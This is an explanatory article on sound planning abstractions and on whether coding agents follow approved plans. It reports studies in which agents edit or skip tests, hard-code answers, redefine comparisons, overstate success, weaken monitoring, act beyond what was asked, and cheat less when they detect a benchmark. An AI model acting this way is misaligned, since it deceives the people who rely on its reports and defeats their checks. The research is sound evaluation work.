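| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| select hotel room | room is available | room is selected |
| apply hotel reward | room is selected; customer has the hotel's reward plan | reward is applied |
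| pay for hotel room | room is selected; customer has a way to pay this hotel | room is paid for and no longer available; if the reward is applied, the customer gains 100 points |
| book Airbnb room | room is available; customer has a way to pay this host | room is booked and no longer available |

The customer, Mary, can choose between two rooms at a hotel and one Airbnb room. She belongs to the hotel's reward plan and has 100 points.

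The engineer wants a high-level model without the details of hotel booking. A new action, "book hotel room", maps to a program that selects the room, applies the reward if the customer has a reward plan, and pays. A new fact, "hotel room booked", is true when the room is selected and paid for. The high-level model replaces the three hotel operators with "book hotel room" and keeps "book Airbnb room", so it has two actions.

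### Sound and complete abstractions

A model may leave some facts open, such as whether a customer has a reward plan. Each way of settling them gives one possible world. A high-level world matches a low-level world if the two agree on every high-level fact at the start and meet two conditions at every step afterwards. If a high-level action is possible, its program must have a run that leads to a matching state. If the program has a run, the high-level action must be possible and lead to a matching state. Logicians call this two-way match a bisimulation.

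The high-level model is a sound abstraction if every low-level world has a matching high-level world, and a complete abstraction if every high-level world has a matching low-level world.

With a sound abstraction, if an agent can prove from the high-level model that a plan is executable and reaches the goal, the plan has a refinement that is also executable and reaches the goal. But the high-level model may lack facts needed to settle a question, even when the low-level model includes them. In the 2024 paper's example, a shipment must travel from a warehouse to a café. Priority shipments can't use route B, and this shipment has priority because it is express. The high-level model omits the shipment's priority, so the agent can't use that model to prove or rule out a plan that uses route B. Any shipment can use route C, so a planner that accepts only proven plans will choose that route.

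If the engineer adds the missing fact and a full list of the routes, the abstraction also becomes complete. Anything that follows from the low-level model about the high-level facts and actions then also follows from the high-level model. So if a planner shows that no high-level plan exists, no sequence of the mapped programs is certain to reach the goal. ABSTRIPS also loses no solutions, but it isn't sound, since many of its abstract plans fail.

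### Three checks

Comparing every possible world would be impractical. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that an abstraction is sound if and only if it passes three checks:

1. The starting facts agree. Each high-level starting fact, translated through the mapping, must follow from the low-level starting facts.
2. Each high-level action's stated precondition holds exactly when its program can run to the end.
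3. Every run of the program has exactly the stated high-level effects.

The second and third checks must hold in every state that the agent can reach by running mapped programs from the start.

To find the right precondition for "book hotel room", the engineer can work backwards through its program. Paying requires a selected room and a way to pay. The program selects the room itself, and it applies the reward only if the customer has a reward plan, so the only conditions that must hold beforehand are that the room is available and the customer can pay. The high-level model would fail the second check if the engineer forgot the condition that the customer can pay, because it would allow bookings that get stuck after the room is selected. It would also fail if the engineer added a reward plan as a precondition, because it would forbid bookings that the program can make.

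The effects follow in the same way. Every run leaves the room booked and no longer available, and a customer with a reward plan also has the reward applied and gains 100 points.

### A booking action that fails

A single action, "book lodging", whose program freely chooses between a hotel room and the Airbnb room, fails the third check. One run ends with a hotel room booked and 100 more points, while another ends with the Airbnb room booked and the points unchanged. The high-level model includes both the booking and the points, so no single statement of the action's effects is true of both runs.

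Splitting the action into "book hotel room" and "book Airbnb room" solves the problem, because the choice then appears in the high-level plan. Alternatively, the engineer can add the fact "Mary prefers hotels" and have the program test it instead of choosing freely, so that the high-level model determines which room the agent books.

A third repair is to make the model less detailed. If Mary needs only one booking, the engineer can replace the facts about rooms and points with "Mary has lodging" and have the program check that she has none yet. Every run now has the same high-level effect, so the action passes. But someone who approves "book lodging" has no say in whether Mary stays in a hotel.

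An action can also fail without offering any choice. Banihashemi and colleagues show this by replacing Mary's exact balance with the fact "has reward benefit", meaning she has a reward plan and at least 100 points. This is sound while no operator reduces the balance, but it stops being sound when they add an operator that redeems 100 points. After booking one hotel room, Mary has 200 points. If she redeems 100, she still has the benefit, but if she redeems another 100, she loses it. The high-level facts are the same before both redemptions, so they can't determine whether she keeps the benefit.

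Splitting doesn't help. "Redeem and keep the benefit" would need a precondition about the hidden balance, so it would fail the second check instead. Adding the fact "has at least 200 points" would determine whether Mary keeps the benefit, but whether she still has 200 points after a redemption depends on whether she had 300 before it, which would require another fact, and so on. Unless the balance has a known maximum, the engineer has to put it back into the high-level model.

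### Refining one step at a time

As in angelic semantics, the agent chooses among a high-level action's runs, but under a sound abstraction the third check ensures that its choice makes no difference to the high-level facts. For any high-level plan and any condition φ on those facts,

if some run of the plan ends with φ true, then every complete run of the plan ends with φ true.

This extends the guarantee from "some refinement" to "every refinement" for the facts in the high-level model. The robot's action "enter room 2", which could either open the door or force it and switch off the alarm, would fail the third check if the high-level model included the alarm. The engineer would then have to split it into two actions, and the owner could see from the plan which one the robot would use.

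The checks also let the agent refine each step separately. After any run of the first program, the low-level state agrees with the high-level state. If the high-level plan is correct, the second action's precondition then holds, and the second check guarantees that its program can run. The third check guarantees that the two levels agree again after that run. The same argument applies to every later step, so no choice within one step can block another. The downward refinement property (DRP) is weaker because it guarantees that the whole plan has a refinement, but a bad choice in an early step can still force the planner to revise that step.

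Refining the steps separately keeps the search small, as independent gaps do in other hierarchies. The steps in the two-bottle problem can't be refined separately, because whether the robot can move bottle A depends on where it put bottle B. The task-level model omits bottle B's position, so "move A" fails the second check.

Banihashemi and colleagues add a caveat for agents with incomplete information. If Mary has two payment cards and only one works, a successful run exists whichever card it is, and an agent with complete information can always find one. But an agent that doesn't know which card works has no single sequence of operators that is certain to succeed.

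### When the environment also chooses

So far, each low-level operator has had a predictable result. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the framework by separating what the agent does from how the environment reacts. In its example, a car drives between numbered locations and may get a flat tyre on any drive. The high-level action "drive and try to fix" has three possible outcomes: no flat tyre, a flat tyre that the driver fixes, and a flat tyre with no spare available.

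The mapping now specifies the program the agent runs and the high-level outcome each run counts as. The third check applies to each outcome separately, so every run that counts as "flat tyre fixed" must have the same high-level effects.

The car must get from location 11 to location 13. The short route goes through 12, which has no spare, so it works only if the tyre survives the first drive. A longer route goes through 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares, so the car will arrive however the environment reacts. Banihashemi and colleagues call the first kind of plan weak and the second strong.

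They prove that a strong high-level plan has a strong refinement if the two levels match and the agent can always finish each high-level action, whatever the environment does. Without this last condition, an unlucky reaction from the environment could leave a program stuck halfway. Someone who approves the longer route knows that the car will arrive, but doesn't know how many tyres the driver will have to change.

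### Generating abstractions automatically

The three checks test an existing high-level model. The 2026 travel-booking paper describes how to build one in small steps. The engineer proposes new actions and facts, and the method works backwards through the programs to calculate the preconditions and effects. It rejects any step that would make the abstraction unsound and gives the reason. If each step is sound, so is the final model. The method doesn't yet handle programs with loops or free choices, and a tool to automate it is still future work.

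Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, calculate the whole high-level model from a low-level model and a mapping. In return, they restrict the mapping:

- Each high-level action must stand for a single low-level operator, plus a condition on the objects it uses.
- Each action must always make a given high-level fact true, always make it false or never change it. It can change a count only by one, and always in the same direction.
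- Whether an action is possible must depend only on the high-level facts.

Their example is a gripper that removes blocks from above block C. The high-level model keeps only whether the gripper is holding a block and how many blocks are above C. "Book hotel room" wouldn't qualify, because its program uses up to three operators.

Other methods look for one solution that works for a whole family of problems, such as building towers of any height. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) abstracts problems with "baggable" types, whose objects the planner can group and count instead of tracking individually. A program solves the abstract problem if and only if the concrete program it maps to solves the concrete problem.

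Language models can propose abstractions without such restrictions, but their proposals come with no proof. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses them to generate abstract models from a detailed model and a description of the intended purpose. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) defines a weaker standard, "approximate" soundness, which requires an abstraction to be sound only for a finite set of problems. A solution to the abstract problem is guaranteed to work for the problems in that set, but may fail on others in the same family. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest that a language model propose the mapping and logical checks accept or reject it, but they have not yet tested the combination.

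### What Mary's approval would settle

Suppose Mary approves the plan "book hotel room 1, redeem 100 points", and the high-level model is sound and includes her balance. Then every complete run leaves her with the room and 100 points. She doesn't need to know how the agent chooses among the runs, and the agent never has to replace her plan because a step has no refinement.

This guarantee covers only the facts in the high-level model, and only at the end of each high-level action. Neither model includes the price of the room, so Mary's approval does not limit what the hotel charges. A program could also change a high-level fact and restore it before finishing, as the robot did when it switched the alarm off and back on within a single action.

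The agent must also run the mapped programs. If it selects both hotel rooms before paying for one, the proof no longer applies, because no mapped program does this. A monitor could detect the problem by translating the agent's log back into high-level actions. "Select room 1, apply reward, pay for room 1" translates to "book hotel room 1", but two selections in a row don't match any high-level action. Banihashemi and colleagues show that the translation is unique if every run of a mapped program contains at least one operator, no finished run can continue, and no complete run of one action's program is also a run of another's or the beginning of one.

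Finally, the low-level model must match the world. In the travel model, a hotel room stays available until the agent's customer pays for it. In reality, another guest could take the room after the agent selects it, and the payment would then fail even though the proof is correct. The engineer could add this event to the model as a possible reaction of the environment. "Book hotel room" would then have a second outcome, in which the room is gone, and Mary could approve in advance what the agent should do in that case.

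## Steps written in ordinary language: "make the failing tests pass"

Mary's approval of "book hotel room" has a definite meaning because an engineer has defined that action in full, down to its individual operators. The steps in a coding agent's plan have no such definition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that, much like Claude Code in plan mode, writes a plan for the user to approve or send back. Once the user approves the plan, the agent can use all its tools, including those that edit files and run commands, to work through the steps.

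Suppose an online shop takes 10 percent off orders of £100 or more. A programmer has written "more than 100" by mistake, so a customer who spends exactly £100 gets no discount. Two automated tests check that this customer is charged £90, and both fail. The agent's plan contains the step "make the failing tests pass", which it could carry out in at least five ways.

| What the agent does | What the test run reports | What a £100 order costs | What the two tests can still catch |
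|---|---|---|---|
| repairs the comparison in the code | both pass | £90 | the same bug, if it returns |
| loosens the tests to accept any price from £90 to £100 | both pass | £100 | only larger errors |
| marks the tests as skipped | no failures | £100 | nothing |
| changes the test settings to leave out the file that contains them | no failures | £100 | nothing, and any other tests in that file stop running too |
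| adds a rule to the code for the exact order in the tests | both pass | £90 for that order, £100 for others | only errors in the added rule |

Strictly, a skipped or excluded test hasn't passed. But the run ends without failures, and many developers would take that to mean the step is done. The shop's owner cares about what customers pay and whether the tests will catch the bug next time, but neither is part of the step as written.

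*AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which allow several reasonable interpretations, from instructions that leave out a key requirement. The step "make the failing tests pass" has an ambiguous goal and also lacks a constraint on which files the agent may change.

Agents do take these shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, yet OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set. Some models edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised a test, gave different answers on successive calls, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. These results don't show how often agents cheat when an honest repair is possible, because the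 altered tests ruled one out. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also reports explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in an environment that made it easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files.

### What the formal guarantees need

Every guarantee in the earlier sections is a theorem about a model, and several parts of that model are missing here.

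Ordered monotonicity holds for every refinement because ALPINE can examine every operator the planner might insert. A coding agent can write a new program and run it, so nobody can examine all its possible actions in advance. Its nearest equivalents to operators are "edit a file" and "run a command", but their preconditions and effects depend on the text of the edit or command. Without stated effects, a reviewer can't compute which states the step might end in, or rule out the bad ones.

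The step "make the failing tests pass" also lacks a rule for what counts as a refinement. Bacchus and Yang's criterion can show that "open, go, close" refines "go", but no comparable criterion determines whether skipping a test is a legitimate way to make it pass. A method library would settle the question, but someone would have to write down the permitted methods.

Finally, the soundness checks compare a high-level action with a lower-level model. The shop's code is precise enough to be part of such a model, but the price the owner wants to charge may appear only in an old email.

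These parts would not help if the model left out what the owner cares about. Suppose an engineer defines the step as a high-level action whose only effect is "no test fails". All five ways have this effect, so the action could pass the soundness checks and still allow any of them. If the engineer adds the fact "the tests and their settings are unchanged", the action fails the checks, just as "book lodging" did, and the engineer has to split it into "change the code" and "change the tests". The owner could then see from the plan which one the agent intends. However, the rule for one exact order would still count as changing the code.

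### Reliable without a guarantee

A step with no guarantee may still be reliable. A guarantee covers every way the agent might carry out the step, while reliability is how often the agent chooses the way the person meant. An agent could choose correctly 999 times out of 1,000 even though no theorem rules out the remaining case.

Coding agents seem to behave acceptably in most real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 sessions. In a public collection, 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8 percent contained a severe case of overstating success. One agent deleted a failing test it could not convert and reported the conversion as complete. In sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own organisation, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent. These figures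 exclude milder cases, and the gap between the two collections shows that a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test shortcut in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the shortcut. Mawer was responding to a Harvard preprint that reported 94 percent of agents cheating once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. With no copies in 200 independent runs, the true copying rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

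There is a strong case for leaving steps in ordinary language. A developer who asks a colleague to make the failing tests pass doesn't add "without deleting them", because both know what tests are for. A capable language model has learned much the same conventions, so it can take account of facts that nobody wrote down. The formal hierarchies did not protect a burglar alarm that the abstract level left out, but a capable agent asked to go to room 2 would probably leave the alarm on without being told.

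Shared understanding also lets the agent adapt. If the shop has since raised the discount threshold to £150, the code may be right and the tests out of date. The agent should then edit the tests, but a fixed rule against touching them would prevent this. Many reasonable goals, such as "make this error message clearer", also have no obvious translation into literals.

When the shared understanding falls short, adding a few words to the instructions can often help. In one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92 percent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 percent of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. With that same wording, OpenAI's o3 still took shortcuts 33 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues let agents abandon a task by flagging it for a person, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on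 Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models do better in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2, its successor, cheated in about 10 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These tentative results suggest that tests could understate how often a model takes shortcuts in ordinary use.

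Shared understanding helps least when the instruction and the context leave the answer open and the agent doesn't ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they identified the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely made agents less willing to act. Most of the instructions were vague by design, so these rates don't describe typical requests, but they do show that capable agents often guess when they could ask.

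### Letting a language model write the planning model

Several research groups have tried to start from ordinary language and supply the missing parts. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a written description into PDDL, a standard language for stating operators, initial facts and goals. An ordinary planner then finds the plan. A critic, which is another language model call, compares the plan with the original description and reports steps that make no sense, so that the first model can correct the PDDL.

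Laule and colleagues ran the finished plans in simulators that the system had not used while writing its models. The 106 test problems came from four planning domains, including the Tower of Hanoi, and the plans had 2 to 557 steps. The table gives the results with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model.

| Method | Plan worked | Plan failed in the simulator | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 2 |
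| PDDLCoder without the critic | 73 | 28 | 5 |
| language model plans directly, reasoning step by step | 79 | 27 | – |

In one domain, where a robot sorts rings onto pegs, the generated plans often moved a ring that lay underneath another. These plans were valid under the generated model, which didn't require a ring to be on top before it was moved.

PDDLCoder thus supplies a fixed set of actions with stated preconditions and effects. The planner guarantees that its plan is executable and reaches the goal in the generated model, but nobody has proved that this model matches the world. The nine plans that failed therefore had the same guarantee as the 95 that succeeded. Translation errors may explain one or two of the failures, since a language model also converted each plan into the simulator's format and spoiled about 2 percent of plans known to be correct.

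Formalising the shop's problem could even lose the benefit of shared understanding. If the generated model contained the operators "repair code" and "skip test" and the goal "no test fails", the planner could skip the tests and prove that it had reached the goal, because it would have no other information about what tests are for.

Translating only the goal is easier, because a person has already written the operators. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six language models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 percent correctly, and the best reached 96 percent. Some failures came from ambiguous wording and others from limits in what the planning model could represent. After a wrong translation, the planner can still return a plan that is provably correct for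 the wrong goal.

These methods have not yet been shown to work on open-ended software projects. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, from November 2026, still evaluates its method on ten planning-competition domains, where a person has already decided which objects and actions matter.

### Checking the plan from outside

Another approach is to let the language model propose a plan and have a separate program check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed doing this in a loop, with the model trying again when external critics find errors. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a small model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 97 percent on one kind of problem with such a loop, using up to 50 rounds at a cost of $2.48. If the checker is sound, every plan it accepts is correct, even if the language model is unreliable.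 But this guarantee depends on the checker's description of the problem, which somebody has to write.

*VeriPlan* (2025) asks the user to supply part of that model as rules. The system translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. The user confirms the rules and decides how strict each one is. A program then checks every state of the proposed plan against these rules. A plan that passes obeys the confirmed rules, as long as the system translated both the rules and the plan correctly. The shop's owner could add "the tests stay unchanged", but the program can't enforce a rule the owner didn't think of.

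PDDLCoder's critic needs no formal rules, and adding it reduced failed plans from 28 to nine. With another language model, Gemma 4, the critic often missed errors, and 31 plans failed. A critic like this can make an agent more reliable, but its approval doesn't prove that a plan is correct.

The shop's tests are also an external checker, and a coding agent that edits code, runs the tests and tries again follows much the same loop. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can change the checker or exploit its gaps. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only blocked edits to them but not code written specially to pass them. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average shortcut rate from 33 to 38 percent. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

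Passing the visible tests also becomes weaker evidence as programs grow. *SpecBench* (2026) compares results on visible and hidden tests for 30 large programming tasks, from data parsers to operating system kernels. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two rises by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length.

### Turning steps into checked code

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction in ordinary language but puts it inside a program that specifies the type of result it must produce. When the program reaches the instruction, a language model writes code to carry it out. A compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs.

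In one example, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes code that subtracts the 50 but returns text. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that found the error only while running the code could already have changed the balance.

The compiler can also limit the code's access to files, networks and tools to what the surrounding program has granted. These guarantees cover any code the model might write. They depend on the compiler, the declared types and permissions, and a "safe mode" that blocks known ways around them. They don't ensure that the code does what the instruction meant.

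On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the generated code. On 392 customer-service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0 percent with DeepSeek v4 Flash, while an agent that made ordinary tool calls with the same model solved 90.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par, but 14 percentage points is a substantial loss to accept for the added checks.

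*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes tools that are closer to the operators of classical planning. Each tool declares what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A program can then check a whole plan before it runs by testing whether each tool's guaranteed result satisfies the next tool's requirements, much as Konidaris tests whether one robot skill can follow another. The paper attributes 45 to 50 percent of web automation errors to incorrect sequences of actions, which such a check could catch. The check is reliable only if the declarations are accurate. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes extending advance checks to the facts and authorisations that each tool call needs, though this is still a research agenda.

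The shop could use permissions of this kind to let the agent edit the code but not the tests or their settings. If the permissions work, the agent can't loosen, skip or exclude the tests, however it interprets the step. It could still add a special case for the exact order used in the tests, so someone would need to read the code or try other orders. If the tests were out of date because the threshold had risen to £150, the agent would have to ask for permission to correct them.

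## Whether coding agents carry out the plans they are given or declare

Permissions can keep the shop's agent away from the tests, but they don't make it follow the rest of its plan. In a typical coding agent, the plan is text in the language model's instructions, and the surrounding program doesn't check the agent's actions against it. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely agents follow their plans.

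Whether an agent follows a plan may depend on where the plan came from. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a plan written in advance. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) had each agent declare its own plan, and *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also examined declared plans. None of the three tested a plan that a person had read and approved.

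### A plan given to the agent

Liu and colleagues analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The tasks were real bug reports from software projects, mostly the 500 in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
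3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validate: run that test again and write others to check the fix.

The study tested four language models under eight plan settings. One used the standard plan and one used no plan. Two left out a phase, either reproduction or validation, and two added one, either running the project's existing tests at the start and end or summarising the changes. Of the last two, one put patching before reproduction and the other repeated the standard plan every five steps.

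Each run gets a compliance score based on three fractions. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't mention. The score is

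compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent read some files, edited the code and submitted its fix without reproducing the bug or validating the result. It skipped half the plan but still scored 0.63, because coverage and order were both 2/4 and fidelity was 1. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and scores 0.93.

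The table shows average compliance under three of the settings. In each pair, the first score is for runs that fixed the bug and the second is for runs that didn't.

| Model | Bugs fixed with standard plan | Standard plan | Plan without reproduction | Plan without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
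| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 |

Devstral-small followed the standard plan most closely. It lost points mainly for running existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider a useful step that the plan lacks. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, so its score rose when the plan left that phase out. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan's phases, but it often skipped phases or did them out of order.

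Compliance was 13 percent lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to be in the models' training data. That comparison covers only 31 problems because the models could solve so few.

### No plan and a poor plan

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini usually navigated, patched and validated, often without reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. A model can therefore get a high compliance score just because the plan matches what it would have done anyway. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, although the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

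Agents often performed worse with a plan that omitted a phase than with no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests by default. With a plan that omitted the reproduction phase, they wrote these tests less consistently and fixed notably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it relied on that phase to catch bad fixes and try again. A person who approves a plan with no testing step may therefore get less testing than if the agent had no plan.

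DeepSeek-R1 had the largest losses because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the resulting errors eventually ended the run. This happened on 349 problems when the plan omitted reproduction and on 413 when the plan merely added a summary at the end, so the losses had little to do with the quality of the plan. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, lost only a little when the plan left it out.

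Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all the models, but it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. An agent can avoid this drift without changing which phases it goes through, so doing so may not raise its compliance score.

### A plan the agent declares

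Oota and colleagues asked three language models released in 2026 to choose one of four planning modes and write a plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan sets out several alternatives. With the plan included in its instructions, the model then carried out the task in an ordinary agent loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last.

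A program then checked whether each declared step matched something the agent did. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could score had a match, in the declared order. Extra actions between steps did not count against a run. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household jobs in a simulated home | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
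| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three rows, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on bug fixing.

Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. On the bug-fixing tasks, Qwen followed 48 percent of its shortest plans, 22 percent of those with four or five steps, and 6 percent of those with eight to ten. Most of this decline could come from the all-or-nothing rule. If an agent had an independent 75 percent chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 24 percent of five-step plans and 6 percent of ten-step plans. The bug-fixing results don't show, then, that Qwen was less likely to carry out a given step when the plan was long. On the household tasks, the rate fell faster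 than this calculation predicts.

The percentages are also rough. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Oota and colleagues also built a separate program for each planning mode to make the agent work through the plan in its declared structure. On the bug-fixing tasks, the hierarchical version raised DeepSeek's success rate from 36.0 to 44.2 percent and Qwen's from 22.3 to 33.0 percent. Much of this improvement is possible without a plan. Running the ordinary loop three times without one and letting a language model pick the best attempt raised DeepSeek's rate to 41.0 percent and Qwen's to 30.4 percent.

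Jia and colleagues used a language model instead of a matching program to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Their framework has separate judges for several kinds of failure, including making a bad plan and failing to follow a good one. On 59 runs of an agent that researches questions on the web, the plan-adherence judge gave the same rating as a person 86.4 percent of the time on a three-point scale, with a correlation of 0.917. One person assigned the human scores and a second checked them, so this comparison doesn't show how often two people scoring independently would agree.

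The judge was less reliable at picking out individual errors. It caught 89 percent of the errors that human annotators had classed as failures to follow the plan, but the annotators had put only 52 percent of the errors it flagged in that class. Jia and colleagues think some of the others were real failures that the annotators had missed. They did not test this judge on coding, because the coding agent in their data wrote no explicit plan.

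### Approved plans and newer agents

There is less evidence about approved plans. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had agents implement 32 plans that 16 developers had accepted, to see whether the agents kept to commitments the developers had introduced, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' complaints about work they had delegated to agents. In 763 reports, or 11.5 percent, the agent departed from the expected course, which in some cases was a plan the user had approved. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents keep to approved plans.

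No one appears to have published a repeat of either the given-plan or the declared-plan experiment on newer models. Liu and colleagues used models that are now well behind the best, and Oota and colleagues used recent but fairly small ones. Anthropic reports that its newer models ignore explicit constraints less often, which suggests that adherence to plans may have improved too, but it didn't measure plan adherence in that report.

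The closest recent evidence concerns standing instructions, which developers keep in a file for the agent to read. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against changes that three widely used coding agents had made to real projects. Average compliance was 59.8 percent, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never. If agents treat approved plans the same way, knowing which steps an agent tends to ignore would be more useful than knowing its average compliance.

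### What a high score can miss

Suppose the agent's plan for the online shop is to find the code that applies discounts, reproduce the wrong price, fix the code and run the tests. An agent that adds a special rule for the exact order used in the tests still completes all four phases in sequence. It gets a perfect compliance score under Liu and colleagues' formula because the formula counts the edit without assessing what it does.

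The matching program has a similar gap. It checks whether the agent attempted each step, while a separate measure covers whether the action worked. It also ignores extra actions, so that it doesn't penalise an agent for searching. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop and take a mug, but the agent had to try two countertops before it found one. However, the program would also ignore a robot switching off a burglar alarm between two steps of its plan. Ordered monotonicity distinguishes between these cases because it forbids inserted steps that change high-ranked facts, whereas the matching program has no list of facts to protect.

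The compliance formula penalises each unplanned kind of work only once, so an agent that ran the existing tests 50 times would be penalised no more than one that ran them once.

Revisions cause a different problem, because a person may have approved only the first version of the plan. The judge in Jia and colleagues' framework checks each step against the plan or, if the agent has replanned, against the new plan. Oota and colleagues similarly told their adherence judge not to penalise a valid revision. This is fair to an agent that has learned something new, but the agent could replace every step and still get a perfect score for following a plan that nobody had approved.

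The matching program, by contrast, is too strict. It checks the agent's actions against the steps the agent first declared, even for a sequential plan, which the agent is supposed to revise. Some of the failed runs may therefore contain sensible changes of plan.

### When a departure is good judgment

Some departures from a plan look like good judgment. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems, where the bug report tends to include the fault's location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Without a plan, each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of this was luck, since only 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues excluded those whose outcome varied across repeated runs with the standard plan. In the cases they examined, the agent had followed the plan, written a faulty reproduction test and kept changing the code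 in a failed attempt to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. They warn that the model may have memorized some of these fixes from its training data.

But an agent may also depart from a plan out of habit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents succeed more often when they gather information before editing and put effort into checking the result, and that each agent's approach changes little with the complexity of the task. An agent that skips testing on every task hasn't decided that a particular task doesn't need it.

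An agent's compliance score is a weak predictor of whether a particular run will succeed. With the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 scored significantly higher in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't, but only by 0.02 and 0.04. For the other two models, the differences could easily be due to chance.

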